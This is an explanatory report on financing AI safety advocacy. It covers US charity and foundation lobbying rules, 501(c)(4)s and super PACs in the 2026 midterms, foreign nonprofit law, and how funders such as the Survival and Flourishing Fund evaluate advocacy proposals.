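Teaching volunteers about AI risk or public speaking is unrestricted, but preparing them to press for a specific bill is grassroots lobbying. PauseAI US uses the term more loosely, so its usage matches the tax definition only when its training concerns a particular bill. The rules are more lenient when a charity writes to its own members.

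Charities need to be careful about advertising shortly before a vote. A billboard that warned about AI and told drivers to call Congress about it, without mentioning a bill, would normally be unrestricted. If it appeared in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised AI bill, the IRS would presume it was grassroots lobbying. The charity could rebut this by showing that it regularly ran such advertisements or that the timing was unrelated to the vote.

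Research has a legal advantage over most other ways of supporting a bill. A study can conclude that Congress should pass the bill, and even name undecided senators, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion and does not tell them to contact anybody. A one-sided leaflet that named the same senators would be grassroots lobbying. A charity can lose this advantage if it writes a study mainly to use in a campaign, then sends it out with an appeal to write to Congress without having distributed it widely beforehand. It must then count as lobbying whatever it paid for the study in the previous six months. In the official example, a charity pays $1,000 for a report in January and $500 in February, and first sends it out with an appeal on 1 August, so it counts only the $500.

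Friday's endorsement is a different kind of problem because a charity may not endorse a candidate at all, even if the endorsement costs nothing. A charity that does so can lose its tax exemption. The organiser's colleagues would have to make the endorsement through a separate 501(c)(4) or a super PAC.

### What a private foundation may pay for

A private foundation cannot choose the expenditure test. The Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* imposes a 20% tax on money a foundation spends on lobbying, elections or certain other purposes. If a foundation gave a charity $50,000 that both agreed would be spent on lobbying, the foundation would owe $10,000 in tax. A manager who knowingly approved the grant could personally owe 5% of it, or $2,500, and heavier taxes follow if the foundation does not try to correct the spending.

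Foundations can nevertheless give to public charities that lobby, and they have two ways to avoid the tax. The more permissive is general support, a grant for the charity's work as a whole. The foundation owes no tax as long as it has not earmarked the money for lobbying, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation can make such a grant even though the charity has openly said that it lobbies its state legislature about mental health law. The foundation generally remains protected even if the charity later loses its exemption for lobbying too much, unless the foundation controlled the charity or already knew that its status had changed.

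A grant is earmarked if the funder and the charity agree on how the charity will use the money, and a spoken agreement is enough. If a programme officer calls a charity and gets it to promise to spend the grant on a phone drive, the grant is earmarked, regardless of the wording of the grant letter.

The other way is to fund a specific project. The foundation can then give up to the amount budgeted for everything except lobbying, and the charity has to find the money for lobbying elsewhere. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying, which makes the limit $180,000. A grant of $150,000 is safe, but a grant of $200,000 exceeds the limit by $20,000, and the foundation owes tax on that part.

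The limit applies to each foundation separately. The IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter to a charity that a foundation does not need to consider a project's other sources of money. Two foundations could therefore each give $100,000 to the project with $40,000 of lobbying, covering its whole budget, and neither would owe any tax.

A foundation may rely on a charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In an example in the regulations, a charity plans a three-year project costing $100,000 a year, half of it for lobbying, and a foundation agrees to pay $40,000 a year. In the first year the charity spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax, because it believed the budget. But if it finds out and still makes the second payment, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, the foundation owes tax on $30,000 of that $40,000. This matters for campaign groups because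 legislators set the timetable, and a group that expected a quiet year may have to move most of its staff onto a bill that suddenly comes to a vote. A foundation that had given the group general support would have no budget to check.

The rules are stricter when the recipient is not a public charity. The foundation must then exercise expenditure responsibility. Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017) describes four steps: the foundation investigates the recipient before making the grant, signs a written agreement on how the recipient will use the money, obtains reports on how the recipient spent it, and reports the details to the IRS. The Finance Committee said that this did not make the foundation an "insurer" of the recipient's conduct. The foundation has to make reasonable efforts, but it need not check the recipient's reports independently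 unless something looks wrong.

These rules cover grants to 501(c)(4)s, which many campaigners set up precisely because such organisations can lobby freely. Oddly, a foundation can give $200,000 in general support to a charity that will use some of it to lobby, but if it gives the same amount to a 501(c)(4), it must forbid the recipient to lobby with any of the money. The foundation could pay the 501(c)(4) to run public meetings about AI risk, but not to ask Congress for a law.

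### Paying one person

When a foundation makes a grant to an individual for travel, study or a similar purpose, it owes tax on the grant unless it meets further conditions. The IRS must approve its selection procedure in advance, though one approval covers later grants under the same procedure. The foundation must choose recipients objectively and without discrimination. The grant must be a scholarship, a prize or an award with a definite aim, such as writing a book or improving a skill. After making the grant, the foundation must collect reports from the recipient, investigate any sign of misuse and try to recover misused money.

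These conditions fit a researcher better than an organiser, because a researcher can promise a paper. A year's salary for an organiser to "keep building the movement" would be uncomfortably close to what Kennedy's aides received. A plan to start ten local groups and write a training manual would be easier to approve because it has a specific objective. Either way, the foundation could not pay the organiser to lobby.

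A foundation could also hire an organiser to do a defined job, such as running a series of workshops, because the Finance Committee said that the conditions limit grants but not contracts for services. Or it could give money to a charity that employs the organiser, but the charity must make its own decisions. If an agreement lets the foundation choose the person who gets the money, the conditions still apply.

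### Donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors

Donor-advised funds are accounts run by a public charity, which may do some lobbying itself. In its 2004 letter, the IRS said that a community foundation, a local public charity that often manages such accounts, could earmark grants to other charities for lobbying if it counted them against its own limit. Under the expenditure test, that limit is at most $1 million a year for the whole institution, so a charity with thousands of accounts has little reason to use it up on one donor's campaign.

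The straightforward way to use a donor-advised fund is to recommend general support for a public charity such as PauseAI US, which then lobbies within its own limits. The fund cannot pay an organiser directly, because the tax code penalises any distribution from these accounts to an individual. It can give to a 501(c)(4) only for a charitable purpose and with expenditure responsibility, and many of the charities that run the accounts refuse to make such grants.

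When a project has a fiscal sponsor, the law treats its spending as the sponsor's. Sponsorship lets a new group receive foundation grants and tax-deductible gifts within weeks instead of months, but it has two drawbacks for a group that wants to lobby.

According to Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023), a foundation cannot fund a sponsored project with a general support grant, which falls under the most generous rule. It has to give a project grant instead and keep the grant within the project's budget for activities other than lobbying. New groups need sponsors most, and they are also the least able to predict how much they will lobby.

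The project also shares the sponsor's lobbying limit with the sponsor's other projects. A sponsor that has chosen the expenditure test and spends $20 million a year may spend up to $1 million of it on lobbying, of which at most $250,000 can go to grassroots lobbying, meaning asking the public to contact legislators. If it hosts 50 projects and divides the allowance equally, each can spend $5,000 a year on grassroots lobbying. Most sponsored projects do not lobby, so a campaign could probably get more than that. But a sponsor responsible for dozens of other projects has good reason to be strict with the one most likely to endanger its tax exemption.

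### Why 501(c)(4) money is scarce

A 501(c)(4) has no ceiling on its lobbying, although campaign work must not be its primary activity, as the Congressional Research Service (2010) explains. But the rules restrict its access to most charitable money. Foundations can fund its educational work but not its lobbying, and money in donor-advised funds is under similar restrictions. A charity that makes an unrestricted gift to a 501(c)(4) generally has to count the lobbying that the gift supports against its own lobbying ceiling.

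That leaves companies, other 501(c)(4)s and individuals who are willing to give without a deduction. The deduction is worth a lot to a rich donor. Under the rules in force since January 2026, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs them $658,750. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million. The difference is much smaller for modest donors, and there is none for people whose yearly gifts to charity come to less than 0.5% of their income, because they can no longer deduct those gifts.

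Some groups deal with this by starting as a charity and adding a 501(c)(4) later. In *Evitable*, Krueger, a professor of AI, asked for up to $1.5 million for a new organisation that would inform and organise the public and press for an indefinite pause in AI development. He told donors that its grassroots lobbying would be limited at first and that a companion 501(c)(4) would follow quickly. Most of the work planned for the first year was work a charity can do without limit, such as media appearances, opinion polling and training materials for other advocates. If a group has both kinds of organisation, it makes sense to pay for all such work with charitable money and save the 501(c)(4)'s money for phone drives and lobbyists.

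### What cautious funders avoid

Many funders are more careful than the law requires. The IRS wrote its 2004 letter because a charity that taught others about lobbying had sent in a list of questions that kept coming up, hoping to correct misconceptions. The answers show how much foundations may do:

- They can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, whichever test the charity uses.
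- They do not have to put a ban on lobbying into their grant agreements with public charities.
- They can fund a project that includes lobbying, within the budget for its other activities.
- They can pay for efforts to influence regulators, and for public discussion of broad social problems.

The law requires a foundation to ban lobbying in its grant agreement when the recipient is a 501(c)(4) or another organisation that is not a public charity. Copying that clause into an agreement with a public charity is unnecessarily cautious, and it stops the charity from using the grant for lobbying that the law would have allowed.

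Fear of vague rules is part of the explanation. *Nonprofit Speech* quotes a House subcommittee which concluded in 1987 that unclear guidelines and the threat of losing tax exemption might keep many organisations from doing even what was permitted. That was a fair criticism of the "substantial part" test, but vagueness is a weaker excuse for foundations today, since the regulations specify almost to the dollar what they may give.

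Memories of 1969 may also play a part. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy, quotes a Professor Katz as saying that the backlash left large foundations "ostentatiously careful" about political controversy. The center disputes the usual story that jealous politicians were punishing foundations for supporting progressive causes. Bundy, who had good reason to resent the Act, wrote in Ford's 1978 annual report that "the troubles of 1969 were not all that bad" and described a foundation that had spent the decade working close to questions of public policy. The Act may have frightened some foundations, but it evidently did not force them to stay out of politics.

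Caution can also be reasonable. Expenditure responsibility takes staff and lawyers' time, which might cost a good part of the value of a $20,000 grant to a 501(c)(4) but would hardly matter for a $2 million grant. A foundation may also worry about its reputation, or think that a campaign is a bad idea. Those are judgements about the grant, not legal obstacles, and applicants would be better off if the foundation said so. Tax law does not require a foundation to refuse general support to an established public charity because the charity does some lobbying within its limits.

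### Britain, the Netherlands and China

Other countries have different rules. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission lets charities campaign for changes in the law when this supports their charitable purposes, and it sets no percentage or cash limit. However, political activity cannot be a charity's only continuing activity, and a charity may never support a party or candidate. A charity also cannot have a political purpose. In 1981 the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International because some of its purposes were to change the laws and policies of governments. A British group whose purpose was to get a moratorium enacted would probably be refused charitable status for the same reason, but a charity for public education about AI could argue for a moratorium as one part of its work.

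PauseAI Global is a *stichting*, or Dutch foundation, which is a common legal form for Dutch nonprofits. A *stichting* has a board and a stated purpose but no members, and it cannot pay out profits to its founders. It need not exist to give away a rich person's money, as the word "foundation" might suggest. Dutch law has no equivalent of the 501(h) ceiling. Whether donors can deduct their gifts depends on a separate tax status for organisations that serve the public benefit. A US private foundation that gives to a *stichting* must normally exercise expenditure responsibility and forbid lobbying with the grant, unless it can establish that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity. The same foundation can give general support to PauseAI US, which is a public charity, without such a ban.

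Chinese law allows very little independent advocacy of any kind. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Overseas NGO Law of the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Research by Shawn Shieh, cited in the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80–90% of their money from abroad before the change and about the same share from domestic sources a few years later.

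Domestic donors have not replaced that money for AI safety. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, which gave mostly to established causes such as health and education. Charities in the United States received $557 billion. One or two of China's 539 billionaires, by Forbes's count, could finance a whole field, but ChinaTalk found that independent AI safety groups there had "basically no money". Government-backed institutions do most of the country's safety work, and they cannot campaign against the government's AI policy.

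## What happens when the money goes into elections?

Two rival networks of super PACs spent about $64 million supporting and opposing candidates for Congress in 2026. The Public First network favoured stronger safeguards on AI, and Leading the Future favoured lighter rules. Their fight made AI more visible as a campaign issue, but there is little evidence that it decided many seats. The candidate they spent the most on lost to someone with similar views on AI.

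The $64 million covers only independent expenditures, which are payments for advertising or other campaigning for or against a named candidate, made without coordinating with any candidate. Including other AI super PACs brings the total to $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### From the donor to the advertisement

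Suppose a donor wants to put $1 million into a race for Congress. If the donor gives it to a super PAC, the super PAC must name the donor in its reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them. If the donor instead gives it to a 501(c)(4), which then gives $1 million to the same super PAC, the super PAC names only the 501(c)(4).

| Step | What the public can see |
|---|---|
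| A donor gives to a 501(c)(4) | Nothing, unless the donor or the group announces it |
| The 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC | The group's name, the amount and the date |
| A donor gives directly to a super PAC | The donor's name and employer, the amount and the date |
| The super PAC buys an advertisement | The amount, the candidate and the company paid |

A 501(c)(4) can also buy election advertisements itself, but must report them to the FEC. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that it cannot exist mainly to pass money to super PACs, because people usually take the limit on its election work to mean less than half of its spending.

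Disclosure can also come too late to help voters. Leading the Future's allies set up a super PAC, Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million on a Senate race in South Carolina. Its last regular financial report before the vote could not cover money that arrived in the final weeks. And a committee can name the company it pays without revealing who did the work. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses two of Leading the Future's committees of hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies.

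### Public First Action and its three PACs

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Of its three super PACs, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First collects money for both sides.

Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026. Many journalists assumed the money would pay for election advertising. In April, Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, and Anthropic disclosed that it had forbidden Public First Action to use the money to influence federal elections. Neither organisation had corrected the earlier reports, which made the network look richer than it was. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and says that neither gift can be used to influence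 the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

Somebody else must therefore have paid for the campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that by April, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, all from donors it declined to name. By the end of September, the total had grown to about $24.3 million, including $15.4 million for the Democratic committee and $7.9 million for the Republican one, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

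The same records list about $4.3 million that individuals gave directly to the three committees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and the Anthropic researcher Peter Lofgren gave $999,900 to the main committee. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave $600,000 across the three. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000. The committees received more than five times as much through the 501(c)(4) as from all named individuals combined.

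Anthropic's money still mattered to the elections, despite the company's restriction on its use. If less than half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending can go to election work, a group that gives $24.3 million to super PACs has to spend more than that on other things. Anthropic's $40 million can pay only for those other things, which lets Public First Action spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. The two kinds of work are also hard to tell apart. One of the group's advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It did not tell them how to vote, so it does not necessarily count as election work.

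### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a super PAC, so it has to name its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have together given another $25 million. The committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not name its donors.

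Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants a single federal framework to override stricter state laws. Its leaders deny that they oppose regulation as such. They supported New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Public First Action mostly defends state laws, though Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could replace them. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) therefore describes the difference between the groups as narrower than "pro" versus "anti" regulation.

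Both groups' announcements need checking against their filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its FEC filing for that year shows $50.3 million. Announced totals can include pledges, which can fall through. The Brockmans, for example, later backed out of giving a second $25 million.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures in FEC records | $26.4 million | $37.3 million |
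| Total midterm spending reported in the press | Over $63 million (its own figure) | At least $54 million |
| Largest source of the super PACs' money | Undisclosed donors, through Public First Action | Andreessen and Horowitz |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $15.0 million for | $8.2 million against |

The press totals are higher partly because the figures for independent expenditures in federal races exclude some political spending. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported a candidate in California. The rest of Public First's $63 million is hard to trace because the public cannot see most of what a 501(c)(4) spends.

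### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district, where the Democratic primary in June 2026 would effectively decide the seat. Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher law than the one New York adopted. Its Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against him. Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million supporting him, and together with two other AI-focused committees it spent nearly $19 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

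Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and told supporters that he would not take cues from either of the big AI companies. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Lasher had been the favourite and that Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave $10 million to help him.

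It is therefore hard to credit Leading the Future with Bores's defeat. The spending made the primary national news and raised Bores's profile, Arizona Capitol Times reports, and he finished a close second. The attacks may have won him some votes as well as losing him others. The $19 million of support arrived during the same campaign, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the attacks. Even if the attacks did keep Bores out of Congress, the candidate who beat him also supports AI regulation.

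Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks the money was partly a message to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would attack them if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they would have help. If he is right, a committee can lose a race and still get its message to other politicians.

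After the vote, Leading the Future also lost a planned $25 million gift, three times what it had spent against Bores. The Brockmans dropped the gift after OpenAI's staff objected strongly to the group's role in the race. Public First Action announced at the end of June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, a period that included the primary. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the other side's spending.

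### The November results

The Democrats won control of Congress. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First had backed won seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future had backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won, with two races still undecided at the time. Its win rate was higher, at least 85% compared with Public First's 59%, but the two groups chose very different races.

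A committee's success rate can be a poor measure of its influence. In a hypothetical example, one committee backs 40 incumbents who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help. On average 38 of them win, so the committee can report a 95% success rate without having changed any result. Another committee backs ten candidates, and its advertising raises each one's chance of winning from 30% to 50%. On average five win, two of them because of the committee, so it has much more influence despite its lower success rate.

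Leading the Future behaved more like the first committee. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Earlier, its Republican arm had spent about $1.26 million supporting two Texas candidates endorsed by Donald Trump. Both won their primaries outright, in races that Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* says "were never close". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of the two networks' combined direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

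A safe seat can still have a close primary, as Manhattan's did. Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in her primary. If the network's money changed any result, this is one of the likelier cases. Measuring its influence properly would require knowing each candidate's chances before the spending.

White's *Election results* separates competitive general-election races from those in which the money backed a likely winner. It also scores earlier spending by AI and cryptocurrency committees in the primaries for 88 seats. The spending achieved its aim in 80 of those seats (91%), but only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side. In races like Bores's, both sides spent heavily, so one side's money was bound to be on the losing side.

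The Republicans each network backed did badly in the more competitive races. Leading the Future and its new ally spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $1.6 million supporting Scott Singer and attacking a primary rival. Singer won the nomination but lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported with about $300,000. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, however, so these results are weak evidence of which network campaigned better.

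Public First's most valuable wins may be Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, because both wrote major state AI laws and will now sit in the House. Some of Leading the Future's winners are less reliable allies. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

### The case for spending, and the replies

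The best argument for spending safety money on elections is that the industry's money would otherwise be unopposed. A state legislator who expects $8 million of attack advertising may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Carson has promised that no official who backs safeguards "will stand alone". Cohen gave for the same reason, telling Transformer that Leading the Future's existence had motivated the gift.

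Voters probably already protect sponsors of AI laws in well-publicised general elections. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will fear those voters much more than they fear industry spending. This argument is less convincing for primaries, where few people vote and many know little about the candidates, so some money to defend sponsors still seems useful there. Spending could also escalate, since both networks raise money by pointing to each other.

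Donors also hope that grateful legislators will take their calls. Their model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. A major bill that the industry wanted later became law, though the spending may not have been the cause. Foushee, whom Public First helped, and Gottheimer, whom both networks supported, are co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI.

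But access helps opponents of regulation more than its supporters. A federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future can therefore succeed with a few well-placed allies who delay or weaken a bill, while Public First needs a majority that will vote for one. Ten seats are a modest start, and no one can judge their value until those members vote.

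### The case against

Election spending could make AI safety one party's cause, which would endanger any law that needs votes from both. Public First tried to work with both parties. Its Democratic arm spent $18.5 million and its Republican arm $7.9 million, but $15 million of the Democratic money went to Bores. In all other races combined, the Republican arm spent more than twice as much as the Democratic one. However, so many of the Republicans it backed lost that its new allies in Congress are mostly Democrats. Taking sides within a party can also make enemies. By helping Foushee defeat a progressive, Public First risked offending a wing of the Democratic Party that had been calling for a slowdown in building data centres.

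Voters may also distrust the money whatever its purpose. Truthout reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants strong AI regulation, urged fellow Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money". Casar was criticizing Leading the Future, but Lasher's victory speech rebuked both sides, and a voter who dislikes AI companies may not care which company employs the donors. Public First can fairly answer that most of the backlash was aimed at its opponent, but its answer would be stronger if voters could see who its donors were.

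The most awkward charge against Public First Action is secrecy, because the group asks AI companies to be open and lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its first policy issue. Transformer called its use of undisclosed money ironic and pointed out that Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs. Cohen replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", which is true. Supporters can add that the two kinds of disclosure have different purposes, since disclosing AI tests helps the public judge a dangerous product and disclosing political gifts guards against corruption. Some donors may also have a good reason to stay anonymous. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given, and they might fear losing their jobs if their employers found out.

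None of this justifies hiding every large donor. Several employees of AI companies gave openly, including one at Google DeepMind who gave $250,000. Public First Action could ask donors of, say, $100,000 or more to give election money directly to its super PACs, and keep the 501(c)(4) for its other work. It would probably lose some gifts, but this would deprive its opponents of one of their easiest attacks.

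### Why individuals have to pay

The ban on election work by charities also applies to private foundations and donor-advised funds. None of them can avoid it by routing money through a 501(c)(4) to a super PAC. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main source of money, therefore cannot buy election advertisements, though Tuna and Moskovitz could buy them with their own money.

Companies without federal contracts may give to super PACs, but advocates who want to restrain the AI industry have good reason not to rely on corporate money. That leaves individual donors, who must be US citizens or permanent residents. Many of the largest named donors on the safety side work at AI companies.

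The funders with the most staff to investigate a proposal therefore cannot take part. An individual who gives to a super PAC usually has to trust its leaders to pick the races, and in 2026 Public First's leaders put more than half of their independent expenditures into one candidate. A charity can still educate voters about AI during a campaign if it does not favour a candidate. Humans in Control's charity, for instance, can train volunteers to raise AI safeguards with everyone who runs in 2028, but somebody else has to pay if those volunteers campaign for a particular candidate.

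## How do funders judge a proposal for advocacy?

Outside elections, an advocacy group can usually apply to a professional grantmaker or a panel of advisers. These funders decide mostly by informal judgement. Some publish criteria and some record their judgements as numbers, but none of the main AI safety funders appears to score advocacy proposals against a published rubric. Funders differ in how many people an applicant has to persuade. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund one enthusiast can be enough, while at the Long-Term Future Fund two lukewarm managers can block a proposal that a third strongly supports.

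### Published criteria, private weights

Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which was open until January 2026, listed six main considerations:

- whether the applicant's theory of change, the account of how the work leads to its goal, justifies the planned activities
- the applicant's record on similar projects
- strategic judgement, meaning well-thought-out decisions under uncertainty
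- awareness of what could go wrong, and a sense of which risks to deal with first
- whether the budget is cost-effective given the project's goals
- whether the sum requested suits the fund.

Coefficient warned that it would weigh its criteria "holistically", so an advocate could not tell in advance whether, for example, a long record of meetings in Congress would make up for doubts about strategic judgement.

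AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed several Coefficient staff in 2026. They do calculate when a question is narrow enough, such as how likely a bill is to get through Congress. Coefficient doesn't hold AI safety grants to the numerical bar it uses for global health, where each dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody earning $50,000 a year.

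Grantmakers spend much of their effort judging people. If an applicant wants to found a think tank, the grantmaker has to guess whether politicians will take the founder seriously. 80,000 Hours often heard the comment "I don't think this person would come across well on Capitol Hill." Grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts, since applicants have a reason to exaggerate their record. These references probably matter more for lobbying than for research, because anybody can read a paper, but the only evidence of how a private meeting went is usually the word of the people who were there.

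A single call can bring in 500 proposals, so speed matters too. One grantmaker described looking for whatever information would let him say no the fastest, which leaves more time for the strongest proposals. But one serious doubt can then end an investigation before the grantmaker learns of the applicant's strengths. A grantmaker who likes a proposal may still have to persuade the donor.

### How the S-process combines opinions

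The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more unusual method. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the "S" stands for "simulation" and that Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together. It works roughly like this:

1. An applicant fills in one form, which also requests a "speculation grant", a quick grant that a single trusted adviser can approve. This grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round. Few get in without one.
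2. Each member of a panel of recommenders estimates how much good the first dollar to each applicant would do, how much money the applicant could usefully spend in total, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders meet several times, argue about the applicants that matter most to the outcome, and revise their estimates.
4. Software then takes turns on their behalf. At each turn it gives a small sum, $1,000 in the 2021 round, to whichever applicant that recommender thinks would make the best use of it.
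5. Tallinn, who provides the money, decides how much weight to give each recommender and can change the final amounts.

Suppose that three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Cal, have $200,000 each to direct, and that the software moves in steps of $100,000. They value the first $100,000 to each applicant as follows:

| | Lobbying group | Research lab | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 5 |
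| Ben | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Cal | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Each $100,000 that an applicant receives, from any funder, lowers every positive value for that applicant by one point. Ana funds the lobbying group first, and then Ben funds the lab. Cal valued the lab and the course equally, but Ben's grant has lowered the lab's value to 7, so Cal funds the course. The second turn goes the same way, and each applicant ends up with $200,000.

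A committee that averaged its members' opinions would have decided differently. The lobbying group's average is 3.3, against 7.7 for the lab and 6.3 for the course. If the committee gave each portion of the same $600,000 to whichever had the highest average at that point, the lab would get $400,000, the course $200,000 and the lobbying group nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) intends this result, and says its system generally favours proposals that at least one recommender is excited to fund. That should help advocacy, which divides opinion more than most research does. In 2024 the fund weakened this effect slightly by adding a simulated recommender whose estimates are the average of the others'. In the example, the simulated recommender's share would have gone to the lab and the course.

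The method favours applicants who can credibly ask for a lot of money. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to each of two groups at 10, and assumes that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the group has all the money it can use. One group could use $100,000 and the other $400,000. After each has received $50,000, the next dollar is worth 5 at the small group and 8.75 at the large one, so the large group keeps getting the recommender's next dollar. A local organising group that asks only for the one salary it needs is at a disadvantage, unless the recommenders correct for this by hand.

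The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that closed in 2025, went through this process in 2024 and received $288,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Six recommenders on the main panel accounted for $185,000 of that, a three-person panel on freedom and concentrated power for $64,000, and the simulated average for $39,000. A fairness panel added nothing.

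Grants to advocacy groups then changed a great deal in a single year, as a comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows:

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
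| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | Closed |

The fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, up from $19 million, but that increase doesn't explain why one group's grant fell by half while two others' grew about tenfold. Encode's increase came almost entirely from the freedom panel, which gave it $504,000 of its $516,000 total, while the main panel gave it $12,000. The groups' work and needs will have changed too, so the composition of the panels can't explain everything. But the fund tells applicants that the outcome varies with who reviews them, and it encourages those who fail to try again with a new panel.

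The process still ran this way in 2026, with the same three panels. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, with results due in September. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund now tells nonprofits that they must have charity status, or a sponsor that has it, to use the application form. This could matter a great deal to lobbyists, because it appears to exclude a 501(c)(4) with no sponsor, which is what the Center for AI Policy was.

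### How long a recommender can spend

thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, served as a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In the last two rounds he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics. The rules expect as much. The fund requires recommenders only to skim each eligible application, because their time is limited.

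The 2025 round produced more than 80 grants, so a recommender who set aside 40 hours for reading and interviews could have spent about half an hour on each winner, with no time left for the other applicants. That is enough time to read a proposal and perhaps look up the founder, but not to call five congressional offices and ask whether they found the applicant useful.

Competition for grants has also increased. In 2021 Mowshowitz struggled to find enough worthy applicants, and a competent group mostly had to avoid giving anyone a reason to reject it. By 2025 the fund received more good applications than it could support, so a group with equally good work could be rejected unless someone on the panel preferred it to many other good applicants.

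The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding, and it generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. The whole process takes six to eight months, a long time for a group following a bill, though a speculation grant can arrive within about a month of approval.

### Averages, predictions and open bids

The Long-Term Future Fund assigns each application to a lead investigator, who scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average clears a threshold. The threshold had risen from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9 when the fund described this system, but that was before 2026 and it may have changed since.

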